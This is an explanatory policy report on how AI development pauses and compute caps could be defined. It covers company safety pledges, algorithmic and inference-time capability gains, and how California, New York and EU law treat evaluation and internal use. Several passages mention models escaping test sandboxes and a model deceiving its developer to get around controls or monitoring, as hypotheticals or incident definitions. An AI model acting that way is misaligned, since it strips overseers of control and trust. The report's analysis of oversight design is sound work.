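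However, Anthropic did not use its defined term consistently. The procedures in the same policy mostly refer to pausing "training", and so does Anthropic's shorter statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, just after it repeats the definition. Later accounts differ too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, for example, describes a commitment to pause "the development and deployment process". A reader relying on one of these versions could reach a different conclusion about whether algorithm research had to stop.

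Anthropic planned to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. It aimed to set the warning level a factor of six in effective compute below the level it considered dangerous. A model just under the warning level at one test would have four times the effective compute by the next, and would still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Training could therefore continue while staff ran the tests. If a model triggered the warning before the required security was in place, Anthropic would pause training and investigate.

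These tests would involve some training. Anthropic expected serious evaluations to need fine-tuning, and it counted a model as dangerous if post-training could make it dangerous for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. For Reflection AI's Beam model, 1% of the pre-training computation would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as the evaluation in the earlier worked example. A pause on every change to the weights would have prevented the tests that Anthropic's pledge depended on.

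Anthropic also planned to log the output of all internal use of its more dangerous models for at least 30 days. Its examples of internal use included both red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and RL training. The rule applied whenever the model was running, so nobody would have had to decide whether a given rollout was for testing or training.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It could not predict such margins with confidence. It dropped the 1% and sixfold figures and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. By May 2025 it had also changed the wording of its pledge, promising in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

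A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines development as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology" and deployment as releasing it "for external impact". A model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards could not be "developed further", except in ways that enhanced safety. Under these definitions, evaluating a model with fixed weights is neither development nor deployment. The same is true of most internal use, but using the model to improve itself or its successor would count as development.

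In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model, and now expect a new model to reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, when its training finishes. OpenAI stops training the new model until it has safeguards, but continues the evaluations that prompted the stop, testing the versions with and without safeguards every month.

OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to "halt further development" of models with critical capabilities until it had "specified" adequate safeguards. Taken literally, this would let the company end the halt by writing down a standard. But the framework also requires safeguards that actually reduce the risks during development, so OpenAI probably did not intend the literal reading. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging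 Face* (2026). By then it had paused some work on a model called Astra while continuing to test it, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

Other pledges used similar verbs. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta would "stop development" of models at the framework's critical level. Neither phrase makes clear whether a company may keep testing a model that it has stopped training. The Seoul pledge is also hard to keep literally, because by the time tests show that a model is too dangerous to develop, the company has usually developed most of it.

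On 24 February 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause. The main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The company now makes recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as dropping the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

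Some conditional promises remain in the version that took effect in July 2026. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will "delay AI development and deployment" until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It can pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

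The 2023 pledge depended on Anthropic's tests of its own models. The new promises also depend on evidence about models that rival companies may not have released, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply. The new policy also does not define "development", so an employee could not tell from the text whether a delay would stop fine-tuning for an evaluation, research on algorithms, or only the next large training run.

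### The evidence needed to end a pause

When an evaluation triggers a pause, ending the pause requires evidence. Suppose a developer stops training a model partway through because a test suggests that the model could help make a biological weapon. If the pause forbids further evaluation, the developer will know no more about the model months later than when it stopped. It could delete the model, but it would have no good grounds for resuming training. If the pause allows evaluation, the dangerous model keeps running, perhaps with its refusals removed and tools attached so that testers can see its full ability.

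A fixed period like the one in the 2023 letter avoids the problem by ending on a set date, even if the danger remains. Another option is to end the pause once developers have safeguards that people can check without running the model. Much of what Anthropic required in 2023 before it could resume training was of this kind, including security to stop criminals from stealing the weights. But securing the weights does not show whether the model will refuse a dangerous request or try to escape from its sandbox, and every round of safety training changes the weights, so the model needs testing again.

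A pause has to allow some evaluation for those risks, so its drafters must set the conditions. A test in which an agent tries to break into other systems needs strong containment. In 2023, Anthropic's rule for a model that had already passed the next danger level was to lock down access to the weights immediately while managers decided whether to delete them. A pause could require such a lockdown by default and let a small group unlock the model for approved tests.

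Even when testing is allowed, it may not show whether a model is dangerous. In explaining its change of policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models had sometimes clearly approached a danger threshold while staff were unsure whether the models had passed it. The models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that it was high. Results like these might never start a pause that requires proof of danger, or end one that requires proof of safety. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards without waiting for certainty. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A pause on training would remove that difficulty, since evaluators could finish a trial before a stronger model replaced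 the one they were testing.

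## 2023 to 2026: capability gains that continue when large training runs stop

Stopping a training run fixes a model's weights, but people can still find better ways to use the model. A model that cannot complete a hacking task in January might complete it in June, with the same weights, if it has better software around it and more computation per attempt. If the pause covers only large runs, developers can also continue smaller ones, which produce better models each year for the same amount of computation. Researchers have measured both kinds of gain, with wide margins of error.

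### Improvements without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is an early review of five groups of techniques: giving a model tools such as a web browser, prompting it better, scaffolding (programs that organise its work into steps or coordinate several copies of it), choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

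To compare these, they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain" for each. Suppose a technique raises a model's test score from 40% to 55%. If the model would have needed five times the training compute to reach 55% without the technique, the gain is 5.

In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a copy fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions picked the best. Together they outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

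| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | more than 10 in programming | none | about 80 |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
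| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions to puzzles | more than 22 in programming | about 0.04% | 1 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | more than 26 in mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Most of the gains were narrow; a calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic and little else. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into ordinary models, so these methods would not produce the same gains again during a pause that began now.

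In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that this kind of training improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, while probably adding less than 20% to the compute actually used. For Anthropic's models, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gains. Roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed no improvement.

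According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model. A compute cap set between the two amounts would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, which is newer and more capable.

### More computation for each question

Inference scaling means improving a fixed model's results by giving it more computation per question, which it can use to reason for longer, check its work or try again. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a small model used this way can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems, although the benefit depends on the task and the method.

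The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made one of the most thorough measurements. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. On the five benchmarks in their main experiment, these limits were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. When a model ran short of space, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. In one version of the experiment, the model was told whether each answer was correct. In the other, it was told only that the answer had been saved.

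AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports gains from raising the token limit without changing the models' weights. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of the institute's set of hacking tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an expected success rate of 80% on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same expected success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours.

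Some of the gain depended on telling the model when it was right, which a user with no answer key cannot do. Extra tokens did little for medical questions, on which every model stopped improving within its usual limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger limit on a hacking benchmark, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. This may reflect which models the researchers tested, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually make better use of large token budgets.

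The cost rises steeply too. In an earlier report on hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of the drop comes from better models, which a pause might delay, and the rest comes from competition and more efficient hardware, which a pause on training would not stop. Before a pause ends, many others could afford some token budgets that only a large company could afford when it began.

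### What a fixed cap buys after two years

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. It comes from better training methods and better data. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, after two years a developer needs a ninth of the original amount. Under a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could then train a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer under a cap *C* can train a model that would have needed *C* × *r*ᵗ at the start.

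Nobody knows *r* precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for recent models and a forecast of about 20 for the following year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same.

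| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP buys after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Worked example | 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, upper end | 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10²⁷ |
| MIRI, expected figure | 20-fold | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The estimates differ partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate directly from individual models and got values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. It describes the method as quite unreliable.

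The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers can reach a level that somebody else has already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not produce new ones at the largest scale. If training runs were capped well below the size of the biggest past runs, new models might therefore approach the existing frontier quickly and move beyond it more slowly.

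A regulator could respond by lowering the cap every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, holding capability steady would mean cutting a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, less than Reflection AI used to pre-train its Beam model. If it falls tenfold a year, the cap would drop to 10²³ FLOP over the same period, a tenth of what the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter Olmo needed by the same 6-FLOP estimate. A rule that at first covered only a handful of companies would then cover non-profit laboratories too.

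### Gains that a developer could pursue as evaluation

Elicitation matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI reports that in one of its exercises, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set a lower limit would have concluded that none of the models could complete the attack.

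A developer can learn from the same work how to get more out of its model. The longer budgets, automatic summaries and repeated attempts that McFadyen and colleagues used can all go into a product or an internal research tool. If a pause defines training as changing the weights, a developer could spend the whole pause improving the software around the model, testing it on benchmarks and keeping whatever worked, and all of this would be genuine elicitation.

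Other gains combine evaluation with a small amount of training. In the puzzle example from 2023, a model wrote programming puzzles and attempted them, and a program checked the answers. The model was then fine-tuned on the correct solutions, which was the only step that changed its weights. A ban on all weight changes would forbid that step, but a cap on large runs would allow it, because it used about 0.04% of the original training compute.

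Research on pre-training is harder to present as evaluation, because comparing two data sets normally means training a model on each, even if the models are small. A pause on all training would therefore stop most of the algorithmic progress in the table, while a pause on only large runs would let much of it continue.

Forbidding elicitation would leave officials with misleading test results. A better rule could let evaluators develop stronger scaffolding during the pause but require permission to use it outside the test. Davidson and colleagues suggested a different precaution, a "safety buffer" like the margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy, to account for improvements that nobody has yet found.

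### How much a pause would slow these gains

Progress during a pause would probably be slower than the figures suggest. Many of the techniques in the 2023 review worked only once models were large enough, so gains from them may run out without new base models. AISI compared the effects of newer models and larger token budgets on its 32-step network attack. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Giving a model ten times as many tokens added at most 59%.

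Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Past estimates of progress include this effect because developers were scaling up throughout the period, but it would disappear under a fixed compute cap.

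The experiments behind this argument used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, but the evidence does not support assuming that progress would stop.

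Research also needs large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described methods that look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A cap would prevent developers from finding out which methods these are, but it would still allow many smaller experiments. A company that had reserved its chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP could instead do ten runs at a cap of 10²⁵, or a thousand runs of 10²³.

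Calero therefore argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* against relying on six-month pauses in training, and recommends limiting the total compute that companies use for internal research and development. This limit would cover the thousand small runs, but officials would have to decide whether evaluations count towards it. Counting them would make safety testing compete with research for the same compute, while exempting them would give developers a reason to label experiments as tests.

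### What to restrain, and for how long

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July, Finke (2026) argues that an upper limit on training compute "will not pause AI development", even if it is lower than what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms will keep improving. Finke still assumes such a limit, because compliance is easier to verify than with a limit on capability, and asks how the agreement should end.

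None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover states that want to leave early. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation, which would propose conditions for raising the limit within that period. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

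One possible condition is that a highly capable model produces nothing harmful when skilled testers attack it for a fixed time. Checking this would require evaluation during the agreement, and possibly some training to build the model.

Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to expire could spend the term preparing to speed up afterward. At the threefold annual rate, five years of algorithmic progress would make the same compute 243 times as effective. If governments then raised the cap tenfold, developers could train models that would have needed more than 2,000 times the original cap when the agreement began.

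*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that holding back progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, which some draft treaties include. Barnett would limit work that makes AI more capable in general, but would let people keep running existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. If inference scaling could make those models dangerous, governments might have to monitor inference too. That would be easier if the dangerous uses needed large clusters of chips, which inspectors would already be watching.

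*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a broader account of what restraint should cover. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Carlsmith wants a system of restraint to stop dangerous development, allow safety research on real AI systems and harmless uses, and include a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. The result would be less like a single pause than a responsible scaling policy that applies again at each new level of capability. It would need evaluation throughout, for both the research and the approvals.

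Algorithmic progress is one of Carlsmith's main worries. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had paused. A developer with a hundredth of the compute would take about four and a half years. At Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate, these times fall to one year and two years. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Preventing all such progress would require surveillance of researchers around the world, which Carlsmith considers frightening in itself.

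Even so, Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by gradually tightening controls on compute. Those years would be the most valuable for safety research, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. Carlsmith weighs this against the harm of delaying an AI that might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes. On rough assumptions about those benefits, a delay is worthwhile if each year of it reduces the risk of losing control of AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. An imperfect cap that lasted only two years would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about two percentage points.

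## 2024 and 2025: how laws separate evaluation from training and deployment

A cap on compute needs a legal definition of which compute counts toward the total, and a pause needs a legal definition of what developers may still do with their existing models. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written both kinds of definition. None of their laws pauses AI development, but anyone drafting a pause could copy the wording. How well it would work depends on how each text treats an unreleased model that its developer is testing or using internally.

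### SB 1047 and "reasonable evaluation"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Both houses passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

The bill's main prohibition would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to infrastructure. It would also have barred the developer from using the model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model", except to comply with the law.

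A developer with a dangerous, half-trained model could therefore have gone on training and testing it, because the exception covers both training and evaluation but no other use. Internal deployment would have been illegal, including using the model to fix the company's payroll software. Using it to write training data for a different model would also have been illegal, because the exception covers only work on "the covered model" itself.

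Someone drafting a pause could delete the words "training or" from this clause, which would then prohibit training and internal deployment of a dangerous model but allow tests. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that ran tests to collect transcripts for later training would break the rule. If the developer ran the tests only to evaluate the model and later decided to train on the transcripts, the pause would need a separate rule about the transcripts, as would an exception modelled on the 2014 virus rule.

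The bill did not define "reasonable", so a prosecutor might have argued that testing a hacking agent on a computer with an open internet connection was not a reasonable evaluation and that the exception did not protect the developer. This would have given the state some control over how companies run dangerous tests, but only after a dispute about each one.

SB 1047 also required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to carry out a much broader stop called a "full shutdown". This meant ending the training, the operation of the model and the operation of every derivative the developer controlled, so it would have ended evaluations and internal use too. The bill required developers to describe when they would order a full shutdown, but did not set the conditions. A pause could use the ban on other uses as its normal rule and keep the full shutdown for emergencies,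 such as a model escaping from its test environment.

SB 1047 also covered improvements that do not change a model's weights. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights, but a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software. This definition covers most of the scaffolding that a developer could build during a pause on training. The bill would have required developers to protect their models against unsafe post-training modifications and to explain how their tests accounted for them. A pause could go further and forbid all such modifications outside a test.

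### "Deploy" in California and New York

Newsom signed a milder bill, *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025), exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, again defined by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, to publish certain information and report serious incidents, but it does not ban risky uses.

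Many of the law's duties depend on the word "deploy", which means letting a third party use, change or copy a frontier model or combine it with other software. The definition excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to a government institute for testing without first publishing the transparency report that the law requires at deployment.

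"Primary purpose" is a looser test than SB 1047's "exclusively". Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to 50 software companies, which use it in their daily work and report its mistakes. If the developer mainly wants the reports, it could argue that it has not deployed the model, even though the companies are using it commercially. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had difficulty arguing that the same arrangement was exclusively an evaluation.

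SB 53 never counts internal use as deployment, because no third party is involved. Separate provisions require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". These developers must also publish their approach to managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must assess and report, but they may keep using the model. If a pause banned training and "deployment" and borrowed SB 53's definition, a company could still use thousands of copies of its newest model to do research.

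The law is less clear about a model that is still in training. It defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training such a model and intends to use that much compute. A checkpoint that has used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore not be a frontier model yet, even though its developer is already a frontier developer. This gap is minor for a transparency law, but in a pause it could determine whether the rules apply to the unfinished model that people are worried about.

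SB 53 mentions evaluation again in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must normally report within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible, since testers create such situations on purpose and would otherwise have to report successful tests. But the exception depends on the test's purpose, so it doesn't cover deception during an ordinary programming test or an RL rollout.

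Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model is an incident only if someone dies or is hurt. An agent that broke out of its sandbox without injuring anyone would not meet that part of the definition. The 22 July text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), copies much of SB 53's wording but omits the injury condition. The bill would therefore count the escape as an incident, and its exception for evaluations applies only to deception.

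New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with a wider definition of deployment. The bill as introduced defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, except "as reasonably necessary" to train, develop or evaluate it, to evaluate other frontier models, or to comply with the law. A company's own use of a model therefore counted as deployment unless an exception applied. For example, a company would have deployed an unreleased model if its sales department used it.

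The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2025 dropped "reasonably necessary" and excepted training, developing and evaluating. This made the exception much easier to use. Under the original wording, a company that gave 2,000 engineers access to an unreleased model might have had to show that its development needed so many, whereas under the new wording it only had to show that they were developing the model.

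New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the amended text, the New York State Senate replaced the definition of deployment with California's, so internal use no longer counts. The act was still not in force in December 2026. Its transparency rules, in the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, take effect on 1 January 2027.

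New York's June 2025 wording would suit a pause better than the wording that replaced it. It covers internal use, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation, so a drafter could remove the first two exceptions and keep the third. California's wording would need a new clause on internal use.

### Testing before release under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research. One, in Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. It would normally cover a university's experimental model, but not a model that a company also uses to serve customers.

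Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer could test a medical assistant on invented patients in a laboratory without having to comply with the Act. If the assistant answered real patients' messages for a week, the exclusion would not apply, even if the only aim was to measure its accuracy. Losing the exclusion would not in itself prohibit the trial, but the Act's ordinary rules would apply.

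This limit depends on where the model acts, which outsiders can check more easily than a developer's intentions. It would be a useful condition in a pause, but it does not settle every case. A hacking agent tested in a sandbox is in a simulated environment only until it finds a way out, and the developer may not know in advance that a way out exists.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) complicate the exclusion for unreleased models. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They cover models that can do a wide range of tasks, particularly those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose a "systemic risk". Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce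 their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

According to the Commission, these duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run. A company should estimate its training compute before starting that run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. So a company may already have duties concerning a model it is testing before release, even though Article 2(8) excludes that testing.

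The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the duties apply because the company plans to market the model. The Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are marketed. A developer that never intended to market its model would then probably have no duty to notify anyone, however large the training run, which would be a serious omission in a pause.

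However, internal deployment can count as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples include a company's internal use of a model when that use is essential to providing its products or services, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to handle customer complaints would meet this description. Using the model to write training code for its successor is a less clear case, because the successor might become a product a year later or might never be released.

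The European Commission could enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Unreleased model under test | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Safety duties from before training; "reasonable evaluation" allowed even if the model is dangerous | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53 | In force | Not deployed; developer still has planning and reporting duties | Not deployment; large developers must assess and report risks |
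| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Replaced | Not deployed | Deployment, unless for training, development or evaluation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Not deployed | Not deployment |
| EU AI Act | In force | Excluded, except in real-world conditions; notification may still be due | Covered if essential to a product or service, or if it affects people's rights |

### Which computation enters the total

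The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under its preamble, this includes anything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission turned this into a general rule to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

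Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. If the data is not publicly available, the developer must count the computation used to generate it, including computation spent on discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. The computation for publicly available synthetic data does not count, since nobody can reliably distinguish that data from other public text.

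The guidelines do not mention RL rollouts by name, but the general rule clearly includes them. The rule about discarded samples seems to mean that unused rollouts count too, so if a model makes 64 attempts at a task and the developer updates the weights on six, all 64 should count.

The Commission exempts "purely diagnostic processes that do not contribute to enhancing model capabilities", and gives evaluations and red-teaming as examples. The word "purely" matters because a developer may also use an evaluation to choose between checkpoints or collect transcripts for training. If the developer trains on the transcripts, they are no different from private synthetic data, and the developer should count the whole evaluation that produced them.

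Failed experiments are exempt too, if they improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This condition made sense when people designed every training run. The guidelines do not cover cases where an AI agent reads the results of many small experiments and designs the next run.

Erben and colleagues proposed a rule for the Joint Research Centre that gives similar results. It counts weight updates and training inputs that depend on the model's current state. It includes RL rollouts but not failed runs, which they compare to earlier published research because both help a developer without being part of any one model. The study does not mention evaluation by name, but its rule would exclude evaluation unless the results became training inputs.

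Unlike the Commission, they would not count synthetic data that could train any model, partly because auditors can't easily identify it and partly because a company that buys such data should not get a lower total than one that makes its own. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble supports counting it. The Commission followed the preamble, which is probably better for a pause, since a developer could otherwise run its largest model for months to produce training data and count none of that work.

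California's SB 53 has a simpler rule, which counts the computing power used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, RL or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. New York's amended act also counts later training, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. No one could reasonably call a test on fixed weights a modification, so evaluation does not count. Rollouts should count as part of the computing for reinforcement learning, although the text does not state this explicitly.

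| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| RL rollouts | Count under the general rule | Count | Probably count |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Excluded if reusable | Not mentioned |
| Failed runs | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded | Not mentioned |
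| Evaluation | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Not named; excluded unless it feeds training | Not mentioned; probably excluded |

California's law explicitly mentions later training, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping just below it, renaming the model and continuing with RL. The European Commission prevents this too, by treating everything the same company does after pre-training as part of one model.

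Later training by another company is harder to deal with. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 53 adds the original run to the later training, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, so it is unclear whether the first company's compute counts toward the second's total. Two companies could therefore evade a pause by dividing the training between them, unless the pause counted all the compute used to train a model, whoever trained it.

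### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pre-training uses 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then uses 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, including all the rollouts, and 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for evaluation.

| | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
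| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Evaluation | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.1 × 10²⁴ |

The total is 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP without evaluation and 1.01 × 10²⁵ with it, so counting evaluation would put the model over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission's rules do not count evaluation, so the Act does not presume that this model poses a systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk on other grounds.

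A small amount of further training could change this result. If the developer later runs a little more than 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, the model passes the threshold and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The same happens if the developer decides to train on the best tenth of its evaluation transcripts. The 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that produced all the transcripts then counts as training compute, even though it was originally spent on evaluation. With about 0.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the new training, the total becomes roughly 1.02 × 10²⁵.

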